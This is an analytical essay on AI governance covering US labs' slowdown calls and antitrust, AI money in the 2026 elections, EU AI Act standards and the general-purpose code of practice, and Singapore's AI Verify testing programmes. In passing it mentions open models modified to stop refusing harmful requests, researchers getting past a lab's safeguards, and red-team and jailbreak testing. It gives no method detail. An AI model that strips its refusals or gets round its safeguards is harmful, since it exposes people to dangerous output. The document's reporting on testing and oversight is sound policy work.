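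A related criticism is that the American labs began to demand a slowdown just as Chinese companies were undercutting them. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites Mozilla's September estimate that open-weight models were just over four months behind the best closed American ones. Customers can run open-weight models on their own computers and adapt them, often for much less money. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would pay less for those shares if AI became a cheap commodity.

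Kristy Loke, who researches Chinese AI governance at King's College London, called the timing "very suspicious" but also thinks the companies are genuinely worried about the risks. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, agrees that many of their views are sincere but warns against letting the companies form a "safety cartel".

Anthropic had warned about biological weapons well before Chinese models surged in popularity in 2026, so the timing is weaker evidence than it seems. *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan Freedom Bunker article that supports Sacks, reports that he was already complaining about those warnings in May 2025.

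The risk is also real regardless of who profits from pointing it out. A developer cannot recall weights once it has published them. People have modified open models so that they no longer refuse harmful requests, and anyone can download the modified versions. The labs' commercial interest is a good reason to have someone else set the threshold and run the tests, but it is very weak evidence about whether the models are dangerous.

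### What rivals may agree on

American antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Amodei wrote in September that, for antitrust reasons, it would help if the government mediated or at least enabled talks between the labs about slowing down. Whether the labs need the government's involvement depends on what they want to discuss.

In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department stated that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to break antitrust law. A recent legal analysis published by Mondaq suggests that AI companies could share information about model flaws, malicious uses, incident reports and defensive techniques in the same way. In June, for example, Amazon's researchers found a way past the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5. If Amazon warned Anthropic and Google about such a flaw, each company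 could fix it and still decide for itself what to sell, when and at what price.

An agreement on pace removes some of that freedom. Suppose three labs agree to delay their next models by six months. Their customers will have to use older models for longer, and no lab has to worry that the other two will win them with a better product. An agreement among factories to produce less has a similar effect. The delay might prevent a disaster, but a safety purpose does not automatically make the agreement legal. Each lab could still decide on its own to wait.

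Many decisions by a standards body would fall between these cases. Joint tests are probably lawful if each member remains free to decide how to act on the results. An agreement not to release any model that fails would be riskier, particularly if the members set a standard that kept out a competitor. Barring the release of failed models would give the Authority real power, but it would also expose the Authority to the most legal risk.

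Officials doubt that the labs need an exemption. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, argued that the law already permits legitimate cooperation on safety. Stanley Woodward, who runs the division now, offered to meet any lab with a concern. The department has also considered new guidance.

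Guidance would reassure the labs about federal agencies' intentions, but it would not bind private plaintiffs. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI's parent. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. The subscribers will have to show that the companies made an agreement, because competitors may reach the same view independently. Even a weak case could make the labs' lawyers more cautious about joint safety work.

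### Money in the 2026 elections

The companies and their leaders also funded rival campaigns in the November 2026 congressional elections, largely through super PACs. These political committees may spend unlimited amounts if they do not coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC, wants lighter regulation. Its affiliated committees support candidates from both parties. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $12.5 million in 2025, according to federal filings reported in Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). Together they had given another $25 million by April 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) reports. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is also a major donor. The group had $31.5 million at the end of June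 after transferring $20 million to its affiliates, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

Public First Action campaigns for stronger safeguards and has its own super PACs for each party. It said in June that it had raised more than $80 million. The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* reports that Anthropic had given it $40 million that year by September. Public First Action does not have to disclose its donors, so filings show its committees' spending more clearly than the sources of their money.

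*The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), an unsigned website that tracks federal filings, gives these figures for spending for or against candidates up to June 22:

| Network | Spending, $ million |
|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 26.3 |
| Public First | 18.9 |
| Meta | 1.9 |

The federal figure understates Meta's effort, because the company's main concern is state law. Meta has set up four political committees to fight state AI rules and planned to spend $65 million in 2026, according to Platformer. Sacks backed a separate group, Innovation Council Action, which planned to score members of Congress on their support for Trump's AI agenda.

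The best-known contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future's Democratic affiliate spent millions against Alex Bores, who had written the state's law requiring frontier labs to publish their safety procedures. An affiliate of Public First supported him, and he lost. Most other candidates backed by either network won their primaries. According to an article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won, one had lost, and two were still awaiting their races. These results are weak evidence that the money worked, because a group seeking allies in Congress has good reason to back likely winners.

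In November the Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress. Leading the Future had supported more than a dozen Democrats in the primaries, so the result was not simply a defeat for it. But in January the companies will face a Congress that is keener to regulate them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is already reworking the FRONTIER Act. Her new version would override only weaker state laws and require audits of recursive self-improvement.

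### Telling interest from conviction

A company's support for a rule is better evidence of conviction if the rule would hurt that company more than its competitors. Anthropic's support for a slowdown that applies to everyone does not meet this standard, because such a slowdown could preserve the lead of whichever company is ahead. Slowing down alone is more persuasive, and Amodei said on November 30 that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks because of concerns about security and alignment. Sacks would reply that such caution is also good business. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes him arguing that a damaging cyberattack would expose the labs to enormous claims.

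Liability would be a better test for both camps. Townhall's column points out that Amodei's September essay did not mention it. Anthropic could support a law that made frontier labs pay for the harm their models cause, even if they had taken reasonable care. Meta, which relies on liability in its argument against regulation, could accept responsibility for what strangers do with any open model it publishes. The European Union has moved partly in this direction and will apply strict liability to standalone software from December 9, 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). But it also regulates the largest models directly, so it is not following Sacks's advice to use liability instead of an approval process.

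OpenAI has called for federal standards and a regulator, while its president, Greg Brockman, has helped fund the main campaign for lighter regulation. Brockman may disagree with his company's policy, but his donations make OpenAI's support for strict rules less credible.

Anthropic's donations fit its stated views better than its legislative work does. The draft bill it circulated would let only a federal judge suspend a model, and only in narrow circumstances. In his November 30 essay, Amodei asked for the government to have the power to block the training and release of dangerous models. Anthropic's legislative work will match the essay if its lobbyists now push for that power.

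Changes of position can also be informative if they follow changes in a company's products. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*). A year later Meta signed the letter supporting open-weight AI. The two statements are compatible because a company can support open models in general and keep its own most powerful one closed. Meta's next few releases will be better evidence than either statement of how much it is willing to give up to be open.

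Anthropic has asked for stricter rules as its business has grown. In 2025 it supported laws requiring labs to publish their safety procedures, and in 2026 it asked for compulsory testing. Amodei says the risks were too uncertain for detailed rules until models such as Mythos made them obvious. But Anthropic's revenue also grew more than sevenfold between the end of 2025 and August 2026, and a richer company can more easily afford to comply with stricter rules. Either explanation could account for the change. It would be easier to tell which was right if Anthropic fell behind its competitors, because a company that wanted the rules only to protect its lead would then have little reason to support them.

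## European AI standards and the code of practice for general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, leaves much of the detail to others. For "high-risk" systems, such as software used in hiring, policing or critical infrastructure, the act sets broad requirements, and private standards bodies work out what companies must do to meet them. For general-purpose models, which include frontier models, independent experts wrote a code of practice under the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the act.

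The standards bodies are CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards organisations such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR. The EU has delegated technical detail to standards bodies since 1985, for products such as toys and medical devices. The AI Act is the first law to use this method to protect fundamental rights, according to *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. An engineer can measure how quickly a toy burns, but how much bias to accept in software that screens job applicants is a political question, and the act gives no figure.

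### How one standard gained legal force

CEN and CENELEC write "harmonised standards" at the Commission's request. Once the Commission lists such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. A company can show that it complies in another way, but that is riskier, so most will probably follow the standard.

By October 2026, only one standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, had reached that stage. It sets out how an AI provider should run its quality management system, the procedures that control how it develops, documents and maintains its AI systems.

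The Commission asked for standards on ten topics, including this one, in May 2023, more than a year before the act became law. CEN and CENELEC missed the first deadline, April 2025, and the Commission issued a new request that June. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives the new deadline as August 2025, but slides by CEN and CENELEC, published by the Council of the EU, give August 2026. Of the requested standards, only EN 18286 was ready by August 2026.

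The drafting took place in JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021. Experts join it through a national standards organisation, which usually charges a membership fee. They write drafts in working groups, where they speak for themselves or their employers and try to reach a consensus. National delegations take the strategic decisions and vote.

Work on quality management started more than a year late because of an argument over ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard. An expert on both the European and international committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that big American technology companies had pushed hard to use it. A Microsoft employee who had edited the international standard was also JTC 21's editor for quality management. The committee eventually agreed to go through the standard line by line and depart from it where the act required.

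The Commission also ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable. The Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) explains that the international standard deals with risks to the organisation, while the act deals with risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the standard's definition of risk, a company might have weighed the harm to a rejected job applicant against its own profit.

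A finished draft goes to a public enquiry. Anyone in a member country can comment, even without belonging to a standards organisation, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) coordinates. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided that AI standards could skip the final vote if the enquiry went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that the committee would then deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version. That saves time, but companies could rely on the first version for years before critics' objections lead to any changes.

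EN 18286 passed its final vote, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026). CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) shows that voting closed on June 11, 2026. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on July 12, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

The Commission then had to assess it. For earlier laws, the Commission had often used outside consultants from Ernst & Young, a firm that also has staff on JTC 21. For AI, it decided to use its own officials and scientists. Their checklist requires, for example, that a standard agree with the law, leave no room for arbitrary choices and contain tests that others can reproduce. About a dozen officials had already reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems, including with the level of technical detail.

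The Commission listed EN 18286 in the Official Journal in October 2026, almost three and a half years after its first request. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that a company following the standard is now presumed to comply with Article 17 of the act, which requires a quality management system. Member states and the European Parliament can still object to the standard, and the Commission would then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the listing.

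The presumption does not cover the rest of the act. A company could have excellent procedures and still sell software that discriminates. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, acknowledged that standards bodies tend to focus on processes, which makes it harder to enforce a particular outcome. Certificates under the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had the same weakness.

### Who sits on the committee

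CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, and the committee's secretariat did not respond when Corporate Europe Observatory asked for one. The group therefore searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee in their profiles or whom others described as members. It added a few more from conference programmes and similar sources. It found 143 people:

| Who they work for | People | Share |
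|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the company representatives came from European firms. Nearly a quarter came from American ones, including four from Microsoft, four from IBM and two from Amazon. Most of the European firms had only one representative each.

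The count is incomplete, because the Commission put the number of experts at more than 200. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to think that self-reporting favoured any group, but consultants have a commercial reason to advertise such work on LinkedIn, so the count may overstate their share. It also gives the same weight to someone who attends every meeting and someone who never speaks. An official on one national committee said that about 20 people there followed the work and at most five wrote the standards.

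The European Commission has given two different answers about the balance between industry and other participants in JTC 21. In January 2025 it acknowledged that industry was still the majority, which it called a functional feature of highly technical standards. In February 2026 it told the European Ombudsman that a March 2025 questionnaire in JTC 21 had found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half. The Ombudsman investigates complaints about EU institutions and had received one from Corporate Europe Observatory about the AI standards.

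The membership may have changed, or the two answers may be based on counts of different people. "Independents" could include consultants with industry clients, for example. CEN and CENELEC keep the detailed results on an internal platform, so outsiders cannot check. In their own reply to the Ombudsman, they did not address the balance of interests, but said they had done more than usual to inform the public, through a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers.

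Companies can also influence standards through the national organisations that vote. *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (Kroet, 2025) puts the corporate share of the national AI committees at 56% in France, 50% in Britain and 58% in the Netherlands. Only two of the British committee's 89 members came from civil society. A multinational can join the national organisation of every country where it has an office, and Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. A delegation's leader must present the national committee's position but can influence how the committee reaches it. One expert described a meeting where people from seven countries supported the same view and later turned out to have the same line manager.

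Microsoft hosted a full meeting of the committee at its Dublin office in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored one in Turin that November. The Commission replied that national organisations take turns hosting and choose the venue, and that the meeting after Dublin was held at a university. Providing a venue is unlikely to change many votes, and a company's ability to assign several experienced employees to the work for years matters much more.

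### What the Commission pays for and controls

The Commission tries to balance this by paying other groups to take part. EU law gives four organisations a recognised place in standards work, and the Commission funds them with these average annual grants:

| Organisation | Whom it represents | Annual grant, € |
|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small firms | 1,650,000 |
| ANEC | Consumers | 1,370,000 |
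| ECOS | Environmental groups | 833,000 |
| ETUC | Workers | 366,000 |

The total of about €4.2 million a year pays for their work on every kind of standard, from household appliances to machinery. None of the four can vote on a standard, but they can still have influence. Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for quality management, risk management and conformity assessment. ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

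The EU also pays some individual experts through a scheme called StandICT. StandICT's entry for EN 18286, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), lists Christian Grafenauer, a StandICT fellow, as a convenor. The payments slightly increase the process's reliance on public money, but they mainly go to people who would otherwise struggle to attend. CEN and CENELEC also receive EU grants, and the national organisations sell the finished standards.

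The Commission's other powers matter more than its grants. It decides which standards to request, sets the deadlines and receives a progress report every six months. Seven of its officials are registered with JTC 21, where they can advise on the law but cannot vote or write the text. Most importantly, the Commission can refuse to list a standard. CEN and CENELEC would still own the standard and could sell it, but it would not give companies the legal protection that makes such standards attractive.

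Refusing a standard is awkward without a replacement, so the act lets the Commission write its own requirements, called "common specifications", if the standards bodies fail. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so but said it would reconsider if it found the finished standards inadequate. Industry groups have opposed a separate Commission proposal to use such specifications more widely, arguing in a *Joint statement on the Commission’s proposal on Common Specifications* that it would create "a parallel structure". Their opposition suggests that companies see the power as a threat to their influence.

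### What the Court of Justice has required

The EU Court of Justice has twice strengthened public control over harmonised standards. In the first case, *James Elliott Construction* (2016), an Irish builder sued the supplier of crushed stone that had damaged a building, and the Irish courts needed to know how to interpret a European standard for the stone. The EU Court ruled that it could interpret harmonised standards because they form part of EU law, even though private bodies write them. It based this partly on the Commission's control over the standards, which includes monitoring the work in detail and checking each standard before publication.

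Two non-profits asked the Commission for copies of four standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, partly to protect the standards bodies' copyright. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court ruled that the public had an overriding interest in seeing standards that have legal effects, since anyone subject to a law should be able to read it without buying a copy.

American courts have similarly insisted that a government agency supervise FINRA and other private bodies, but the European rulings also give the public a right to read the rules. That right could weaken the standards bodies' finances, since they support themselves partly by selling standards.

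Neither ruling settled how open the drafting must be. The European Commission argues that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is listed in the Official Journal, and that the public therefore has no comparable right to drafts, minutes or lists of participants. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho noted that the Court had taken no position on these documents. By the time a company's preferred wording becomes law, it may be too late to find out who proposed it.

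The Commission also rejected a suggestion that the committee follow the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflicts of interest. It said this would exclude the companies that build AI systems and deprive the committee of their expertise. This is a good argument against banning company employees, but it is not a reason to withhold the names of their employers from the public. The committee's online membership list shows only the national organisation that appointed each expert, so even the Commission cannot use it to count how many work for the same company.

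European Ombudsman Anjinho closed the case on November 25, 2026. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission meaningfully reviews standards before it approves them. Anjinho nevertheless made several non-binding suggestions and encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open.

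### How late standards delayed the law

Most of the act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a postponement, and the EU adopted it in July 2026 as European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Missing standards were one of the main reasons. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives the new dates:

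- December 2, 2027, for systems used in sensitive areas such as employment, education and policing
- August 2, 2028, for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products

The first group of companies gained 16 months and the second gained a year. Some people involved told Corporate Europe Observatory that large technology companies might be delaying the European standards on purpose because they preferred international ones. There is no direct evidence of this, and the two-year deadline was ambitious because standards often take many years. Although the Commission could refuse a weak standard, it had no power to make JTC 21 finish an adequate one. The postponement shows that companies can benefit from a slow committee even if nobody intends the delay.

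JTC 21 had published 18 documents by late 2026 and was working on 35 more, according to a Luxembourg government fact sheet from Portail Qualité. The published documents include technical reports and a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists. As of October, EN 18286 was still the only one listed for the AI Act. Standards on risk management, data, cybersecurity and other central topics were in development, so companies had a presumption of conformity for their management procedures but not for most properties of their products.

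### Who wrote the code of practice

The act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, a year before most of the high-risk rules were originally due to apply. Standards could not have been ready in time, so the act provided for a code of practice. The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models, which the act describes as posing "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in several American proposals.

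The AI Office chose independent chairs and vice-chairs to write the code. They included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Nuria Oliver and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals asked to take part, and the Commission received 430 written submissions. The companies that build the models also had workshops with the chairs that other participants could not attend.

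Corporate Europe Observatory argued in January 2025 that, because of these workshops, model providers would do most of the work on the code. That prediction, made halfway through the process, probably went too far, because the chairs controlled the text. In JTC 21, by contrast, a company's employee can be the editor of a standard. Still, the workshops let the companies explain which clauses they would refuse to accept, and the chairs had reason to listen because signing was voluntary.

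The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final code on July 10, 2025, about ten weeks late. At least two changes made it less demanding:

- **Discrimination:** The first two drafts included large-scale discrimination among the risks that every developer of the most capable models had to assess. The third moved it to a list of additional risks to consider. The final code has four compulsory risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. Companies must also consider whether a model poses other systemic risks, including to fundamental rights.
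- **Copyright:** The third draft asked companies to make reasonable efforts to find out whether data collected by others had respected website owners' refusals to let AI companies copy their material. The final version dropped this measure.

These changes suit the companies, but the private workshops may not have caused them. Companies also made their arguments in public, and researchers disagreed about whether discrimination belonged in the same category as biological weapons.

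The safety chapter remained more demanding than the White House accord in one important respect, because it normally requires companies to bring in qualified, independent outside evaluators. A company can do without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be acceptably safe, or if it searches early and cannot find anyone qualified. The shortage of evaluators could make the second exception fairly common. Companies also choose their own evaluators, so the conflict of interest that distorted pollution audits in Gujarat remains.

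### Who signed and what refusal means

By early August 2025, 26 companies had signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. None was Chinese. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, saying that other parts would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far.

Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the act. Meta later opposed shared standards in the United States as well. In Europe, refusing to sign did not exempt it from the act, which still requires it to document its models, adopt a copyright policy and, for models with systemic risk, assess and reduce that risk.

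A signatory can use the code to show how it meets these duties. A company that refuses to sign must show the AI Office that its own methods are adequate and can expect more questions. The European Parliament notes that only a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity, so the AI Office could still penalise a signatory that followed the code if it found that the company had broken the law.

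The Commission's powers to enforce the duties took effect on August 2, 2026. Through the AI Office, the Commission can demand documents, obtain access to a model and test it with its own staff or outside experts. It can order a company to reduce a risk and, if necessary, restrict the model or remove it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

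These powers fill the largest gap in the White House accord, which specifies no penalty for companies that break their promises. They also make the code depend heavily on the Commission. Its AI Office organised the drafting, and the Commission judged the code adequate and now enforces the law. The AI Office has no independent board, so commissioners worried about trade or innovation could discourage it from acting against a large company.

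Enforcement also requires knowing exactly what companies promised. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, is a legal analysis of one part of the code. That part requires a company to divide responsibility for systemic risk into four roles: overseeing it, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The company must give the people in these roles enough money, staff, information and computing power. The analysis adds a detailed checklist because the wording still needed clarification more than a year after the code appeared. Anyone checking the four layers of the White House accord will face similar questions, but no agency has the authority to answer them.

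As of October 2026, the Commission had still not requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models. Such standards would give frontier labs the legal certainty that the code lacks. If JTC 21 took on the work, the labs could also put their own employees on the committee that writes the text, instead of persuading independent chairs.

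## Industry bodies founded by the state in Singapore and China

Government agencies in Singapore and China run industry bodies themselves, whereas the European Commission supervises private standards bodies that it does not own. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation develops tests for AI systems and accredits testing firms. It belongs to the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which both promotes and regulates the country's digital industry. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, leads China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a group of AI companies. Both bodies work mainly through voluntary tests and promises.

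### Who owns and governs the AI Verify Foundation

The AI Verify Foundation is a non-profit and a wholly owned subsidiary of IMDA, according to its *About the Foundation*. Josephine Teo, Singapore's communications minister, announced its launch in June 2023. Microsoft's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation* (2023) lists seven founding "premier members", including IMDA, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Aicadium, the AI centre of the state-owned investment company Temasek. The foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* now lists nine: Amazon Web Services, Dell, Google, IBM, IMDA, Microsoft, Red Hat, Salesforce and Resaro, a firm that tests AI.

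Under the AI Verify Foundation's membership charter, each premier member appoints one voting representative to a governing committee. General members have no vote. With nine premier members, six representatives make a quorum and six votes can amend the charter. Seven of the nine are American technology companies, including IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat. If they voted together, these seven could outvote IMDA on any question before the committee.

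But the committee mainly gives guidance on strategy, products and membership. According to a note to the charter, premier and general members are not legally members of the company and have none of the rights that Singapore's Companies Act gives to such members. IMDA keeps those rights as the owner. The companies can influence which tools the foundation builds, but nothing in the charter lets them take control of it from the government. IMDA may rarely need to overrule them, but outsiders can't tell because the committee's meetings are confidential unless it decides otherwise.

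The foundation's executive director, Lee Wan Sie, also works for the government. She is IMDA's director for AI governance and safety, according to the OECD speaker profile *Wan Sie Lee*. She also heads policy at Singapore's AI Safety Institute, which tests and evaluates models. If the foundation publicly opposed IMDA's AI policy, its director would be opposing a policy she helps to run.

It is less clear who funds the foundation. The charter sets no membership fees and leaves members' rights and obligations to separate agreements. Neither the charter nor the FAQ gives IMDA's contribution to the foundation's budget. The foundation charges nothing for accrediting a testing firm or introducing a company to one, and IMDA has been working on a subsidy for companies that pay for tests.

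Premier members vote on the foundation's advice and product plans and have regular contact with the agency that regulates them. Some members had a business interest in what the foundation would promote. In IMDA's *What the Premier Members of AI Verify Foundation have to say*, Aicadium wrote that it was committed to developing third-party laboratories for testing AI. General members can help with tools and standards. The accountants' association ACCA, quoted in the AI Verify Foundation's *What our general members say*, joined partly to contribute its members' experience of auditing and internal controls.

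### Tests that anyone can download

IMDA and Singapore's data protection commission released the first version of the AI Verify toolkit in May 2022, a year before they had a foundation to look after it. Companies including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, DBS Bank and Singapore Airlines helped develop it. The accompanying framework sets criteria for 11 principles, such as fairness, safety and accountability. The software tests conventional AI, such as a program that sorts loan applications, for fairness, robustness and how well people can explain its decisions. IMDA's *About artificial intelligence (AI)* warns that the toolkit can't test generative AI or guarantee that a system is safe or unbiased.

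The foundation released a second tool, Project Moonshot, for that purpose in May 2024. Its partners included MLCommons, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Alibaba's Damo Academy, so it drew on both American and Chinese expertise, which few bodies did at the time. Moonshot uses standard questions to test applications built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. It also supports red teaming, in which people or software try to make an application produce bad output. One sample question is whether nasi lemak is an Indian rice dish served with braised chicken. Nasi lemak is a Malay dish, but a model that does well on American tests might get this wrong.

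Both tools are free and open-source, which makes them useful to small companies and lets outsiders inspect them. But a company can also run them privately, fix only what it chooses and publish only the good results. *Architecting Singapore's Digital Future*, IMDA's annual report for 2024/25, counts more than 30,000 downloads of Moonshot, but downloads don't show whether products became safer.

Government backing gives these methods a route to wider use. Enterprise Singapore, a government agency, reports that Singapore has proposed an international standard for testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8, which builds on IMDA's toolkit and guidelines. The members of ISO, the international standards organisation, are national standards bodies, so a government can propose a standard in a way that a group of companies can't. If other countries adopt the standard, results from different testers should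 become easier to compare.

### What the 2025 pilot tested

In February 2025 the foundation and IMDA launched a pilot that brought together 17 organisations with generative AI applications and 16 specialist testing firms. About half were based in Singapore, and the rest came from eight other places, including the United States, Britain, France and Hong Kong. Some chose their own partners, while the foundation matched others. The tester could not be the organisation that had built or used the application, and it had to test the whole application, not only the model inside it.

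The foundation concentrated on applications because a safe model can still be part of an unreliable product. A hospital may connect it to the wrong records, for example, or a bank may use it for advice that the law restricts. The AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes how each organisation first decided which risks mattered most. The examples below show how much these varied:

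| Organisation | Tester | Application | A risk it worried about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkmate | Advai | Fact-checker for suspected scams | Attackers trick it into calling a fraud genuine |
| Fourtitude | AIDX | Chatbot for public services and utilities in Malaysia | Answers that offend religious, cultural or racial sensitivities |
| MIND Interview | Fairly | Screening of job candidates | Unfair bias |
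| Standard Chartered | PwC | Draft emails from wealth managers to clients | Breaches of the rules on investment advice |
| Changi General Hospital | Softserve | Summaries of medical reports | Wrong facts or wrong advice on monitoring a patient |

Inaccurate or incomplete answers were the most common concern. Twelve of the applications served an organisation's staff and five served the public. Only five of the tests used general benchmarks, because these could not show whether, for instance, a chatbot had correctly read a company's own documents. Testers instead wrote questions for each application, simulated unusual situations or used hostile prompts. Thirteen of the 17 had trouble finding or creating suitable test data.

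The hospital case shows why it can help to examine an application's intermediate steps. Softserve compared the application's final summary and recommendation with a doctor's, but it also added two checks. It checked the facts that the model had extracted from the reports, then used the decision tree in the medical guidelines to work out what those facts implied for the patient. The first check catches errors such as a miscount of the polyps in a colonoscopy report. If the facts are right but the recommendation is wrong, the mistake must have come later. The extra checks also used ordinary software, so they depended less on one AI model judging another.

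Most testers used AI models as judges because people could not read enough answers, and they used human experts to check the judges. Leigh Bates of PwC said that a judge might be biased if it came from the same family as the model it was judging, although PwC had not seen this in its own assessments.

The tests were fairly small. Many took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, and most testers used a few hundred test cases. That is enough to find common faults but not rare ones. If each answer has a probability *p* of being seriously wrong, the chance of seeing at least one bad answer in *n* independent tests is

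1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

In 300 tests, a fault that occurs once in 100 answers has about a 95% chance of showing up, but one that occurs once in 10,000 answers has only about a 3% chance. In a guest article in the pilot report, Safeer Mohiuddin of the testing firm Guardrails AI says that catching the rarer fault with 99.99% confidence takes about 10,000 tests. The correct number is about 92,000, and 10,000 tests would miss the fault more than a third of the time. Testers can improve the odds by concentrating on the prompts most likely to cause trouble, as in red teaming. Two firms in the pilot ran tens or hundreds of thousands of cases.

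IMDA and the foundation wanted to learn how companies chose risks, designed tests and dealt with problems, but did not ask to see the test results. This probably made it easier to recruit banks and hospitals, which would not want a regulator to see an embarrassing score. But it means the pilot cannot show how many of the 17 applications were safe, or whether any company withdrew one that failed.

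Participants asked for common standards, accreditation of testers and more automation. The foundation and its parent have since acted on the first two. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, published in January 2026 after a consultation, sets out tests for five risks: false statements, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks and hostile prompts. It also advises companies on how much testing to do and what score is good enough. The AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* describes an earlier draft that covered four risks and left out bias.

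A permanent sandbox replaced the pilot in July 2025. By May 2026 it had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors, according to a recap by the AI Verify Foundation (2026). The applications included a chatbot that offers emotional support to children and one that gives junior doctors guidance on diagnosis and doses. Other Singaporean regulators can observe the tests, but participants can refuse to let them. The FAQ mentions no duty to report a dangerous result to anyone.

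### The foundation as a judge of testers

In October 2026 the foundation began to assess companies, though these were AI testers and not AI developers. It accredited five: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. The scheme was created because nobody had clearly defined a qualified tester, according to The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026). Vulcan's co-founder, Alex Leung, said many testers may run only free benchmarks or generic hostile prompts against a client's system, which he did not consider enough.

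An applicant must show that it can perform the tests it offers and that it has a sound record, adequate finances and enough staff. It must also commit to doing business in Singapore. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* states that accreditation covers only a defined set of risks and lasts 12 months. An accredited firm's approval does not guarantee that a product is safe, and it does not cover changes the developer makes after the test. At the launch, IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, said that a firm accredited for one kind of test may not be competent at another, according to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026).

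The foundation had already worked with all five firms in the 2025 pilot, so it had a chance to see how they operated. That is useful when few people know what good testing looks like, but working together may also have made the firms harder to turn down. Advai and Ernst & Young had expressed early interest but were not among the first five. Their absence does not show that the foundation rejects weak applicants, because they may not have applied, or the foundation may still have been assessing them.

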